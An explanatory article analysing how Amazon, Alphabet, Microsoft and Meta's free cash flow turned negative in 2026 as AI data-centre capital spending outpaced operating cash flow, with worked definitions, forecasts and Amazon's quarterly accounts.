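# The fall in Big Tech's free cash flow during the 2026 AI spending boom

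## What free cash flow measures, and why large technology companies had so much of it

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. For about a decade Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) produced a great deal of it. In 2026 the four companies spent so heavily on data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) that their combined free cash flow turned negative. In May the Financial Times' *Big Tech’s $725bn AI spending spree sends free cash flow* gave analysts' forecast for the four's third quarter as roughly $4 billion, compared with an average of $45 billion a quarter since the Covid-19 pandemic. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) lists the actual results, which add up to a deficit of about $26 billion.

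### Cash and profit

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in from its operations in a given period, before it buys any buildings or equipment. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, which in this case means mostly data centres and the servers and chips inside them. The formula is a subtraction:

free cash flow = operating cash flow − cash capital expenditure

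In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet had $39.069 billion in operating cash flow and $44.924 billion in capital expenditures, so its free cash flow was −$5.855 billion (Search Engine Journal, 2026).

Investors watch free cash flow because it shows roughly what a company can use to service its debts or pay its shareholders. *Non-GAAP Financial Measures*, staff guidance from the US securities regulator, the SEC, accepts the formula but tells companies not to imply that they can spend the result as they like, since many have debt repayments and other unavoidable costs that the formula leaves out.

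Profit can be very different from free cash flow. Suppose a company has operating cash flow of 100 and buys servers for 60, which it expects to last six years. It pays the 60 at once, so its free cash flow is 40. When it calculates profit, it spreads the cost over the six years, deducting 10 a year as depreciation. Leaving out tax and everything else, its profit is 90.

The next year the business grows. Operating cash flow is 130, and the company buys another 150 of servers, again with a six-year life, so free cash flow is −20. Depreciation is 10 on the old servers plus 25 on the new ones, so the company reports a record profit of 95 in the same year, without any accounting trickery. If it then stops buying servers and operating cash flow stays at 130, free cash flow rises to 130 while profit stays at 95. Over the life of the servers both measures deduct the same 210, provided the servers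 last six years.

Fortune (2026) reported that the quarter in which Alphabet's free cash flow was −$5.855 billion was also the most profitable in corporate history, with a profit of $112 billion. Depreciation explains only part of the gap between the two figures. About 69% of the profit came from unrealised gains on Alphabet's stakes in the rocket company SpaceX and the AI developer Anthropic. The shares had risen in value, but Alphabet had not sold them, so it received no cash. The rest of the profit was about $35 billion.

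Amazon's accounts show both effects. In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported net income of $30.3 billion, including $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake. That quarter it recorded $18.9 billion of depreciation and similar charges, and paid $44.2 billion for property and equipment.

### Quarters, trailing years and fiscal calendars

Amazon's headline free cash flow figure covers the trailing twelve months, meaning the latest four quarters combined. For the year to March 2026, it was $1.2 billion. For January to March alone, free cash flow was −$17.2 billion, calculated from figures in the same release using Amazon's own definition.

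Amazon's cash flow varies from quarter to quarter mostly because of the season. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that Amazon collects heavily in the fourth quarter, then has to pay its suppliers after the holidays. In 2025, only $17.0 billion of its $139.5 billion in operating cash flow came in the first quarter. A twelve-month sum evens out these swings but reacts slowly, because only one of its four quarters is new each time. By September 2026, Amazon's free cash flow was −$33.5 billion for the quarter and −$42.4 billion for the twelve months, so most of the year's outflow had come in three months.

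Quarterly and twelve-month figures are easy to mix up. Om.co's *What I Learned about Hyperscalers’ AI Spend* (2026) lists first-quarter cash flows of $12 billion for Meta, $16 billion for Microsoft and $10 billion for Alphabet, alongside $1 billion for Amazon, which it labels as a twelve-month figure. The column adds up to $39 billion, but the four companies' actual total for the quarter was about $21 billion.

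Differing fiscal years also complicate comparisons between the companies. Microsoft's fiscal year begins in July, so January to March 2026 was the third quarter of its fiscal 2026, and July to September 2026 is the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Its quarters still match calendar quarters. Oracle, a database and cloud company often compared with the four, ends its fiscal year in May, so its quarters straddle the calendar ones. Epoch AI assigns each Oracle quarter to the calendar quarter it overlaps most.

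### Leases

A company can also rent a data centre or its equipment, and US accounting rules divide these leases into two kinds. An operating lease is ordinary rent, so every payment comes out of operating cash flow and lowers free cash flow. A finance lease is much like a purchase on credit, with little cash paid at signing. The interest comes out of operating cash flow, but repayments of principal are recorded under financing activities, a part of the cash flow statement that the standard free cash flow formula leaves out. Equipment obtained this way can therefore have very little effect on free cash flow.

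This is also why published capex figures for the same company can differ. Microsoft's figure of $45.2 billion for July to September 2026 includes finance leases, so subtracting it from operating cash flow would understate the company's free cash flow, which was $18.6 billion. Epoch AI includes new finance leases in its broad capex series, which is useful for studying how much capacity the companies are building, but counts only cash purchases when it compares the cash they spend with the cash they bring in.

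In *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*, the Reuters reporters Murugaboopathy and Dogra wrote that by 2027 the five "hyperscalers" (companies that run data centres on the largest scale, here the four plus Oracle) would spend more on capex than they generate in free cash flow. That comparison makes little sense, because free cash flow is what remains after capex. Their data make the more sensible comparison between capex and operating cash flow.

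### Each company's own version

Standard accounting rules do not define free cash flow, and the companies' versions differ. Amazon subtracts its purchases of property and equipment, but first reduces them by the money it receives from equipment sales and incentives, which came to $3.7 billion in the year to March 2026. This adjustment gave Amazon free cash flow of $1.2 billion for the year, instead of the $2.5 billion deficit that the investor site Webull uses.

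Meta, by contrast, subtracts more than the formula requires. It also deducts finance-lease principal, reasoning that it needs the equipment however it pays for it. In the second quarter of 2026, it had operating cash flow of $31.9 billion. Subtracting $30.1 billion of purchases and $962 million of lease principal left $784 million (Meta, 2026). Without the lease deduction, free cash flow would have been $1.7 billion.

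Christian Leuz, an accounting professor at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that companies have discretion over how they treat share-based pay (shares given to staff as part of their wages) and leased data centres, and that the real free cash flows of many hyperscalers are "probably worse" than reported.

Amazon discloses enough to test this. The table starts from its reported $1.2 billion for the year to March 2026.

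| Change to the calculation | Effect on free cash flow |
|---|---|
| Stop netting off sale proceeds and incentives | −$3.7 billion |
| Subtract finance-lease principal, as Meta does | −$1.6 billion |
| Subtract share-based pay | −$19.8 billion |
| Subtract operating-lease rent | None: the $15.8 billion has already come out of operating cash flow |
| Count newly leased assets as if Amazon had bought them | Up to −$26.3 billion, but disputed |
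| Count equipment received but not yet paid for | None until Amazon pays; the unpaid amount grew by $17.0 billion |

Share-based pay matters most among the adjustments that analysts commonly accept. Companies work out operating cash flow by starting from profit and adding back costs that used no cash, and pay in shares is one of these. Breaking Into Wall Street's *Free Cash Flow in the Age of AI Hyperscalers*, from a finance-training site, argues for deducting it anyway. Its comparison is with a homeowner who pays a caretaker 1% of the house each year instead of a wage: no money changes hands, but after five years the owner has only 95% of the house. A lender may care less, since dilution does not stop a company paying its debts. There is a real cash cost too. Meta paid $4.3 billion in the second quarter for taxes on its employees' share awards, and this sits under financing, outside free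 cash flow. (Deducting both this and the full share-based pay would count some of the cost twice.)

Subtracting share-based pay and finance-lease principal turns Amazon's $1.2 billion of free cash flow into a deficit of about $20 billion, so Leuz is right about the level, at least for Amazon. The objection explains much less of the fall. The same deductions reduce the previous year's $25.9 billion to $3.5 billion, so free cash flow dropped by roughly $24 billion on the stricter measure and $25 billion on Amazon's own. Share-based pay was present in both years and shrank slightly between them.

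His point about leased data centres is harder to settle, because companies have not yet paid most of the money. The Footnotes Analyst, an accounting site, recommends treating the value of newly leased assets as capex, with an offsetting adjustment for rent, so that companies that rent can be compared with companies that buy. Breaking Into Wall Street disagrees, arguing that signing a ten-year lease at $100 a year does not cost a company $772 today (the present value of the payments), and that leases are much easier to cancel than debt.

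The first half of that reply seems correct for a measure of cash, but the second half looks weak for AI data centres, because walking away from a lease could be expensive. According to Moody's *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), tenants often guarantee to make up any shortfall in the building's value if they leave early or do not renew. Meta signed four-year initial leases worth $12.3 billion for one campus and backed them with guarantees that start at about $28 billion. It recorded no liability for the guarantees because it judged that a payout was not probable.

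Moody's, a credit rating agency, counted $969 billion of future lease payments at the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet begun, up from $231 billion a year earlier. The companies had not yet paid any of that $662 billion, so it did not affect any measure of free cash flow based on cash paid, but the payments will reduce their cash in later years.

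### The asset-light years

Before the AI boom, the companies' free cash flow was so large that the choice of definition seldom mattered. Investors called the companies asset-light because they earned large profits with little physical equipment. A search engine or an office program costs a lot to write but very little to supply to one more customer, so revenue could grow for years without a matching increase in buildings and machines. In *AI Overdrive*, Cingari (2026) dates this period from the 2008 financial crisis and describes more than a decade in which cash accumulated and margins widened.

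Alphabet is a good case to follow year by year. These are its free cash flows in billions of dollars, from Macrotrends' *Alphabet Free Cash Flow 2010-2024*:

| 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.1 | 16.7 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 22.8 | 31.0 | 42.8 | 67.0 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 72.8 |

That is about $445 billion in eleven years. According to figures in Visuwire's *Alphabet (GOOGL) Free Cash Flow History*, Alphabet kept 26 cents of every dollar of revenue as free cash flow in 2021 and spent only 27% of its operating cash flow on capex.

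The Financial Times put the four companies' combined free cash flow at an average of $45 billion a quarter since the pandemic, equivalent to $180 billion a year. Amazon was the least asset-light of the four because it also runs warehouses and delivery networks. In 2024 its free cash flow was $38.2 billion, or 6% of its sales, compared with nearly 21% for Alphabet.

Low capital spending explains part of this free cash flow, and growing cash from operations explains the rest. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) puts the four companies' total capex since 2000 at just over $1.19 trillion, of which they spent $406 billion in 2023 and 2024. They therefore spent a combined average of around $34 billion a year from 2000 to 2022. Calcbench's *The Stunning Capex of AI Hyperscalers in Context* (2026) reports that the operating cash flow of the four plus Oracle rose from $262.5 billion in 2020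 to $602.8 billion in 2025.

Much of the cash went to shareholders, through dividends and through buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares. Alphabet began buybacks in 2015 and Meta in 2017. Figures in AJ Bell's *Are big technology firms spending too freely?* imply that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together bought back about $48 billion of shares in a single quarter at the peak in 2021. Amazon was again the exception, and has bought back none since 2022. In 2025, well into the boom, Meta still spent $26.3 billion on buybacks and $5.3 billion on dividends, out of free cash flow of about $43.6 billion.

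The companies also saved money and bought stakes in other businesses. The Flossbach von Storch Research Institute, part of a German asset manager, calculates that five years ago the five hyperscalers had $209 billion more in cash and similar assets than they owed, even without counting their more volatile investments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts 4,281 investment deals by Alphabet alone between 2011 and 2024.

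As late as February 2024, a commentator quoted in Bloomberg's *Big Tech’s $140 Billion Cash Haul Points to Shareholder Returns* (2024) told investors to expect most of the excess free cash flow to go back to shareholders. The four and Apple had just taken in a record $139.5 billion of operating cash flow in one quarter. Capex was already rising, but for a while operating cash flow rose with it, so free cash flow hardly changed. In 2025 Alphabet's capex rose from $52.5 billion to $91.4 billion, and its operating cash flow also rose by about $39 billion. Its free cash flow was $73.3 billion, half a billion more than in 2024.

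## The May 2026 forecast of a decade low, and what happened

On 8 May 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capex for the year. That spring, stock analysts did not expect operating cash flow at any of the four to grow enough to cover the increase in capex, as Alphabet's had in 2025. They forecast combined free cash flow of $4 billion for the third quarter, compared with the usual $45 billion, and expected the total for 2026 to be the lowest since 2014, when the companies' revenues were about a seventh as large.

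*Tech Giants’ Cash Reserve Shrinks Amid $725 Billion AI Investment*, PYMNTS's summary of the article, misstates the forecast as a fall in free cash flow by $4 billion instead of to $4 billion. A drop of $4 billion would have left the four companies with $41 billion.

### The analysts' estimates

The estimates came from Visible Alpha, a data service that collects forecasts from stock analysts and averages them into a consensus. Analysts forecast each company separately and rely heavily on the budgets that managers announce. In May, Amazon's announced budget for 2026 was still $200 billion.

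They expected Amazon to spend about $10 billion more than it brought in over the year, Meta to burn cash in the second half, and Microsoft to do so in at least one quarter. Alphabet's free cash flow would stay positive for the full year but fall to its lowest level in more than a decade. They also expected cash generation to improve in 2027, as the new data centres began to earn revenue.

### Epoch AI's trend lines

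Epoch AI reached a similar result without using analysts' forecasts. It took the operating cash flow and cash capex of five companies (the four plus Oracle) from their regulatory filings and fitted an exponential growth curve to each total. The data ran from the second quarter of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and capex by about 70%. If both kept growing at those rates, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and the five companies' combined free cash flow would reach zero.

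The arithmetic is short. At these rates, capex as a fraction of operating cash flow grows by a factor of 1.70 ÷ 1.23 each year, or about 38%. The lines cross when the fraction reaches 1, so:

years to crossing = ln(operating cash flow ÷ capex) ÷ ln(1.70 ÷ 1.23)

If capex is 0.85 of operating cash flow, the formula's numerator is ln(1 ÷ 0.85), or 0.163, and its denominator is 0.324. Dividing them gives 0.50, so capex would equal operating cash flow in half a year.

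When capex is this close to operating cash flow, the growth rates have little effect on the date when it overtakes cash flow. If operating cash flow grew by 30% a year instead of 23%, the crossing would come only about five weeks later. For a company whose capex is half its operating cash flow, the crossing is 2.1 years away on the trend, and the same change in growth would delay it by more than five months. Epoch AI's date for the whole group was therefore bound to be more reliable than its dates for individual companies.

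Those dates varied widely by company. On Epoch AI's trends, Oracle had already crossed and Amazon was crossing at about the time of the analysis. Alphabet would cross around the first quarter of 2027, Meta around the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft around the third quarter of 2028.

Epoch AI noted that starting the operating cash flow curve at different points between early 2022 and mid-2023 moves the group's crossing anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, and that adjusting for seasonal patterns delays it by about a quarter. It described the exercise as a simple extrapolation and did not present it as its considered forecast. The curves do not account for the extra operating cash flow that new data centres might bring in.

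The two forecasts nearly agree once Oracle is added to the analysts' figure. Analysts expected the four companies to have $4 billion in free cash flow. Oracle was already burning cash, so including it puts the total for the five at about zero or slightly below, which matches Epoch AI's forecast. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both forecasts relied on results up to March 2026 and neither could include the companies' later budget increases.

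### The third quarter

The table sets both forecasts beside the results.

| Company | Analysts' forecast, May 2026 | Epoch AI's crossing date | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About −$10 billion for the year | About the time of the analysis | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Positive for the year, lowest in over a decade | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Negative in the second half | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
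| Microsoft | Negative in at least one quarter | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |
| The four | About +$4 billion for the quarter | – | About −$26 billion |

Platformonomics calculates that the four companies' free cash flow over the trailing twelve months fell from $150.6 billion in June 2026 to $62.4 billion in September. The September total replaces the third quarter of 2025 with the third quarter of 2026, so the later quarter must have been about $88 billion worse. That implies a surplus of about $62 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

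The result was $30 billion below the analysts' forecast, and Amazon accounted for most of the shortfall. Its share can only be estimated roughly, by inferring what analysts expected from Amazon in the quarter from the $10 billion outflow they expected for the year. Amazon had already reported an outflow of $17.2 billion for January to March, so they must have expected an inflow of about $7 billion over the other three quarters. Amazon's free cash flow was about $16 billion in the last quarter of 2025. If analysts expected the same in the last quarter of 2026, they expected outflows of around $4.5 billion in each of the second and third quarters, and the actual third quarter was $29 billion worse. If they expected $25 billion in the last quarter, Amazon's shortfall was a little under $25 billion, which is still four-fifths of the total.

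Amazon's second quarter fits this reading. Its July cash flow statement shows an outflow of $7.7 billion for the quarter, between those two guesses (Amazon, 2026). So the forecast for Amazon seems to have been accurate until June and then badly wrong.

One reason is that Amazon raised its 2026 budget from $200 billion to $220 billion in July, after the May forecast (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amazon also probably spent more of its budget earlier in the year than analysts had assumed, which would explain some of the third-quarter miss. It spent $96.3 billion in the first half, after sale proceeds and incentives, and Platformonomics puts its third-quarter capex at $78.7 billion, including finance leases. If Amazon keeps to its budget, only about $45 billion remains for the fourth quarter.

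Even so, Amazon will almost certainly miss the full-year forecast as well. To finish 2026 with an outflow of only $10 billion, it would need about $48 billion of free cash flow in the fourth quarter, three times as much as in the same quarter of 2025.

The other three companies had a combined free cash flow of $7.4 billion in the third quarter. By the same reasoning, analysts expected them to have between $8 billion and $13 billion, so the combined result was fairly close. This was mainly because Microsoft's surplus more than covered the deficits at Alphabet and Meta.

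Delays may have slightly helped Microsoft's free cash flow. Its capex for the quarter, including finance leases, was $45.2 billion, against a plan of about $50 billion. According to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, this was also less than analysts had predicted, and chief financial officer Amy Hood blamed delays in capacity that Microsoft was expecting from other companies. It is unclear how much this helped free cash flow, because if the late capacity was mostly leased, most of the $5 billion difference would not have come out of free cash flow.

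The full-year forecast for Alphabet also looks likely to be wrong. In *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, Rijo (2026) reports operating cash flow of $127.1 billion for the first nine months. The quarterly capex figures add up to $132.0 billion, so free cash flow for the period was negative $4.8 billion. Alphabet's budget implies another $63 billion to $73 billion of capex in the fourth quarter. To finish the year with positive free cash flow, it would need at least $68 billion of operating cash flow that quarter, compared with about $52 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

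### Where the trend went wrong

Epoch AI correctly predicted when the group's combined free cash flow would turn negative. The four companies other than Oracle had a combined deficit of $26 billion in the third quarter, and including Oracle could only widen it. The predictions for individual companies were less accurate. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, three quarters earlier than its trend implied, and Meta's turned negative in the third quarter, a year earlier than its trend implied.

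Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that Meta had a deficit of $2.12 billion after finance-lease principal payments. Those payments were just under $1 billion in the previous quarter, so Meta very probably had a deficit on Epoch AI's measure too.

Epoch AI's dates describe smooth trend lines, and a single quarter can fall below zero before the trend does. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in both the second and third quarters, but it still totaled $19.7 billion over the trailing twelve months. Part of the third-quarter deficit came from a $5.2 billion European Union fine, which 王 mentions among the causes, but the quarter would have been negative without it.

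*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) puts the five companies' capex from January to September at $556.9 billion and their operating cash flow at $542.9 billion. That is a deficit of $14 billion, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier. Capex had never before exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011.

That deficit came from Amazon and Alphabet, whose accounts show outflows of $58.4 billion and $4.8 billion over the nine months, or $63 billion together. Microsoft, Meta and Oracle must therefore have had a combined surplus of around $50 billion, though the periods do not match perfectly because Oracle's latest quarter ended in August. The five companies together still had a surplus of at least $12 billion through the end of June, so it was the third quarter that turned the nine-month total negative.

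Ehsan does not give the previous year's capex and operating cash flow, but they can be calculated from his other figures. The companies paid out $115.7 billion to shareholders in the first nine months of 2025, which was 27.4% of their operating cash flow. Operating cash flow was therefore about $422 billion, and capex, after allowing for the surplus, about $279 billion. So operating cash flow grew by about 29% in a year and capex doubled, compared with 23% and 70% in Epoch AI's trend.

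Analysts would have seen the same thing at Alphabet in July. Kataria (2026) notes in *Alphabet postQ* that the company's second-quarter revenue beat the Visible Alpha consensus by 2.2%, in the same quarter that its free cash flow turned negative.

The table applies Epoch AI's formula at both sets of growth rates.

| Capex as a fraction of operating cash flow | Months to crossing on Epoch AI's trend | Months to crossing at the 2026 pace |
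|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 13 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 26 | 19 |

The faster spending brings the crossing forward by seven months at 0.50 but by less than two months at 0.85, which is why the date for the group held.

In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capex was $35.7 billion, or 78% of its operating cash flow of $45.8 billion. At the group's growth rates, capex would have caught up with operating cash flow in about nine months, close to the date Epoch AI got from Alphabet's own trend. Capex growth of 70% a year is about 14% a quarter, but Alphabet's capex rose 26% in the next quarter while its operating cash flow fell 15%, so capex already exceeded operating cash flow that quarter.

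Meta's weaker side was its operating cash flow, which rose by about 9% from a year earlier in the third quarter, to $32.8 billion. Its capex rose by 80% over the same period, only slightly faster than the group's trend.

### More equipment and dearer equipment

The companies raised their budgets for 2026 several times during the year. These are the figures that Platformonomics collected, in billions of dollars:

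| Budget as of | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | The four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | 140 or more (estimate) | 640 or more |
| July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

The totals combine figures that the companies define differently. Amazon's figure covers cash purchases, Microsoft's includes finance leases, and Meta's includes principal repayments on finance leases. At the midpoint of each range, the plans grew by about $85 billion, or 13%, between January and October.

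Most of this happened before the May forecast. The four had added $65 billion to their plans when they announced their first-quarter results, and the Financial Times' total of $725 billion is still within October's range. So analysts already had the year's total spending roughly right. They were wrong about how it would be divided between the companies, especially at Amazon, and probably about how much would come in the third quarter. The four spent more than $210 billion in that quarter, 22% more than in the previous one and equal to 84% of their capex for all of 2024.

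Part of the increase in the budgets covered higher prices for the same equipment. AI servers need a lot of memory, and the rush to build data centres had strained the supply of memory chips and other components, pushing up their prices. Microsoft said that higher prices would add $25 billion to its capex for the year. Meta gave rising costs as one reason for adding $10 billion to its forecast.

A company that buys more servers has more computing capacity to sell or use, and can hope to earn its money back. If it spends the same extra amount because server prices have risen, its free cash flow falls by just as much, but it gets no extra capacity.

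No such split is available for Amazon. Its July results list the supply of memory chips among the risks to its forecasts, but give no figure for the effect of higher memory prices on the budget. The same wording appeared in Amazon's April results, when the budget was still $200 billion, so it is poor evidence that memory prices caused the $20 billion increase, though they may well have contributed.

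Microsoft and Meta therefore attributed at most $35 billion, or about two-fifths, of the roughly $85 billion increase to higher prices. The true share could be higher, because Amazon and Alphabet added about $40 billion between them, and some of that was probably due to higher prices too. It could also be lower if Microsoft had already allowed for some of the price rises in January, when its budget was only an estimate.

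Higher prices explain much less of the growth since 2025. If Microsoft's $170 billion budget includes the full $25 billion, the same purchases would have cost $145 billion at the old prices, so inflation added about 17%. Amazon's capex is due to rise 72%, from $128 billion in 2025 to $220 billion in 2026. Even if Amazon faced the same 17% inflation, its budget would buy 47% more than the year before. Capex across the five companies doubled in the first nine months, and the same adjustment leaves an increase of about 70% in what they bought.

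The companies were buying more because their cloud businesses were renting out computing power as fast as they could install it. Sales growth at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rose from 28% in the first quarter to 37% in the second and 39% in the third. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking up the capacity almost as quickly. Microsoft had just spent less than it planned, but Hood told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." She expected capex to be more than $50 billion the next quarter.

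## Amazon: from a small surplus to a $42 billion outflow

Amazon's free cash flow was $1.2 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, down 95% from the previous twelve months. These figures are often attributed to the first quarter of 2026 alone, but in that quarter Amazon had an outflow of $17.2 billion.

Amazon published the cash flows for both periods side by side in its April results, so the sums are easy to do. In billions of dollars:

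| | Twelve months to March 2025 | Twelve months to March 2026 | January to March 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 113.9 | 148.5 | 17.0 | 26.0 |
| Purchases of property and equipment | −93.1 | −151.0 | −25.0 | −44.2 |
| Sale proceeds and incentives | +5.1 | +3.7 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Free cash flow | 25.9 | 1.2 | −7.2 | −17.2 |

Amazon also had a deficit in the first quarter of 2025, because it pays many of its suppliers after the holidays. Treating $1.2 billion as Amazon's free cash flow for the first quarter of 2026 overstates that quarter's result by more than $18 billion.

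The same confusion came up in July. Gerut (2026), in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, listed free cash flow of −$7.6 billion among the second-quarter results, compared with $18.2 billion a year before. Both are twelve-month figures. Free cash flow for the second quarter alone happened to be almost the same, at −$7.7 billion, but for the second quarter of 2025 it was only $1.1 billion, far below the $18.2 billion reported.

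### Eight quarters of figures

Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow had been falling for well over a year before it turned negative. Amazon (2025) reported $47.7 billion for the year to September 2024 and $14.8 billion for the year to September 2025. Amazon (2026) reported $11.2 billion for calendar 2025, about three-quarters less than in the year to September 2024.

The table shows the decline from the end of 2024, in billions of dollars. Capex is net of sale proceeds and incentives, as Amazon counts it. The last column gives free cash flow for the final quarter of each period.

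| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Latest quarter alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 115.9 | 77.7 | 38.2 | 19.6 |
| March 2025 | 113.9 | 88.0 | 25.9 | −7.2 |
| June 2025 | 121.1 | 103.0 | 18.2 | 1.1 |
| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 | 1.3 |
| December 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 | 16.0 |
| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 | −17.2 |
| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | −7.6 | −7.7 |
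| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 | −33.5 |

Amazon's business brought in more and more cash for most of this period. Between the first and last rows, operating cash flow rose by $52 billion, or 45%. Capex rose by $133 billion, to 2.7 times its earlier level, so the entire decline in free cash flow came from spending.

### The third quarter

Amazon reported capex of $77.3 billion for July to September 2026, while analysts had expected $58.7 billion. After sale proceeds and incentives, capex was $75.9 billion, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), more than double the $34.2 billion of a year earlier. Operating cash flow was about $42.4 billion, leaving a free cash outflow of $33.5 billion.

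The analysts' estimate was reasonable, since splitting the remaining budget evenly would have put about $62 billion in each of the last two quarters. Excluding the finance leases in Platformonomics' figure, Amazon has about $48 billion of the budget left for the fourth quarter. If it keeps to that, the analysts' error was mostly about timing. Had Amazon spent what they expected, its third-quarter outflow would have been around $15 billion, and the difference would have come out of its fourth-quarter cash flow instead.

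It would be odd, though, for capex to drop 37% in a single quarter when Amazon says it cannot install equipment fast enough and told analysts in October to expect a significant increase in 2027. Amazon may go over budget, or more bills than usual may have come due in the third quarter. Amazon can pay for equipment some time after delivery, and in the first quarter alone the amount it owed for equipment grew by $9.9 billion.

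The timing of Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, also made the third quarter look a little worse. In 2026 Amazon held the sale in June in most large countries, whereas the 2025 sale fell entirely in the third quarter. Amazon (2026) estimated that third-quarter sales growth would have been about four percentage points higher without the change. Some cash probably shifted to the second quarter too, since operating cash flow grew by 40% from a year earlier in that quarter and by only 19% in the third. Over the two quarters combined, which removes most of the distortion, operating cash flow grew by 29%. This is still far below the growth in capex, and a few billion dollars more from Prime Day would have left a very large deficit.

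### Why profit was a poor guide

Amazon's net income for the second quarter was $62.6 billion, more than three times the $18.2 billion of a year before. In the same three months its free cash flow was negative. The cash flow statement in Amazon's July results explains the difference step by step:

| Second quarter of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Net income | 62.6 |
| Remove non-operating gains, mostly on Anthropic | −53.4 |
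| Add back tax charged but not yet due | +17.7 |
| Add back depreciation and similar charges | +20.0 |
| Add back share-based pay | +6.0 |
| Changes in stock, unpaid bills and other working items | −7.6 |
| Operating cash flow | 45.4 |
| Capex, after sale proceeds and incentives | −53.1 |
| Free cash flow | −7.7 |

The largest adjustment is for Anthropic. The gain on Amazon's stake brought in no cash, like Alphabet's gains on its own stakes, so Amazon subtracts it from net income. It did the same with most of the $16.8 billion gain in the first quarter. Some of the tax in the third line is also on these gains, since Amazon deducts the tax from profit now but will generally owe it only when it sells the stake.

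In the third quarter the gains distorted the comparison the other way. Net income fell slightly, from $21.2 billion to $20.7 billion, but the 2025 figure had included a $9.5 billion gain on the Anthropic stake, so the decline doesn't show that AI spending was reducing profit. Operating income, which excludes such gains, rose 61% to $28.1 billion.

Operating income is a better measure than net income of how Amazon's business is doing, but it is hardly more useful for judging cash flow, because it reflects the cost of equipment only through depreciation. In the second quarter, depreciation and similar charges were less than half of what Amazon paid for property and equipment.

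### Investments and borrowing

Free cash flow excludes the cash a company spends on stakes in other companies. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, as reported in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026).

Amazon reports payments like these together with acquisitions on a single line of its cash flow statement. That line rose from $1.7 billion in the first half of 2025 to $39.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Free cash flow in the first half of 2026 was −$24.9 billion, so Amazon needed a total of $64.7 billion beyond what its operations brought in.

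Amazon borrowed almost exactly that amount. It took on $67.0 billion of new long-term debt in the half-year, compared with $0.7 billion a year earlier, and $53.4 billion of it came in the first quarter. Amazon had no dividends or buybacks to cut, so borrowing was the obvious source. On the July call, an analyst asked where the money for the next couple of years would come from. Chief financial officer Brian Olsavsky answered that Amazon had issued debt and had many other options, but he gave no plan (transcript published by VectorShift, 2026).

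Anthropic is also a large customer of Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Herrera reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion there between May 2026 and April 2036, however much it uses. These payments count towards Amazon's operating cash flow, but Amazon's investments in Anthropic do not count against its free cash flow. If Anthropic used some of Amazon's money to pay its AWS bills, Amazon's free cash flow would rise without any new cash from outside. This can't have made a big difference so far. Amazon invested its $18 billion over several years, and even if all of it had come back within a single year, it would be about a tenth of Amazon's annual operating cash flow.

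### Jassy's case for spending

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, argued in his 2026 letter to shareholders that a fast-growing cloud business should expect a deficit. Amazon published the letter when the budget was still $200 billion.

AWS has to buy land, power equipment, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can charge customers for using them. A data centre then lasts more than 30 years, and servers and chips last five or six. According to Jassy, the free cash flow from an investment becomes attractive a couple of years after the equipment enters service. While AWS is growing quickly, Amazon has to pay for new capacity before the older capacity has paid for itself, which reduces its free cash flow.

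On the July call, he said Amazon starts spending on a data centre about two years before the servers go in, but buys the servers only a few months ahead, when it can see what customers want. Servers and networking equipment take slightly less than three years on average to break even, he said. Most AI customers were signing contracts of at least five years, so the equipment should generate good cash flow for two or three years after breaking even.

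To see what these numbers imply, suppose Amazon spends 100 on servers that bring in 34 a year, after running costs, for the next six years. The servers pay for themselves in just under three years and return 204 in total. If Amazon makes the same purchase every year, it is short by 100 in the first year, 66 in the second and 32 in the third, and has 2 left over in the fourth.

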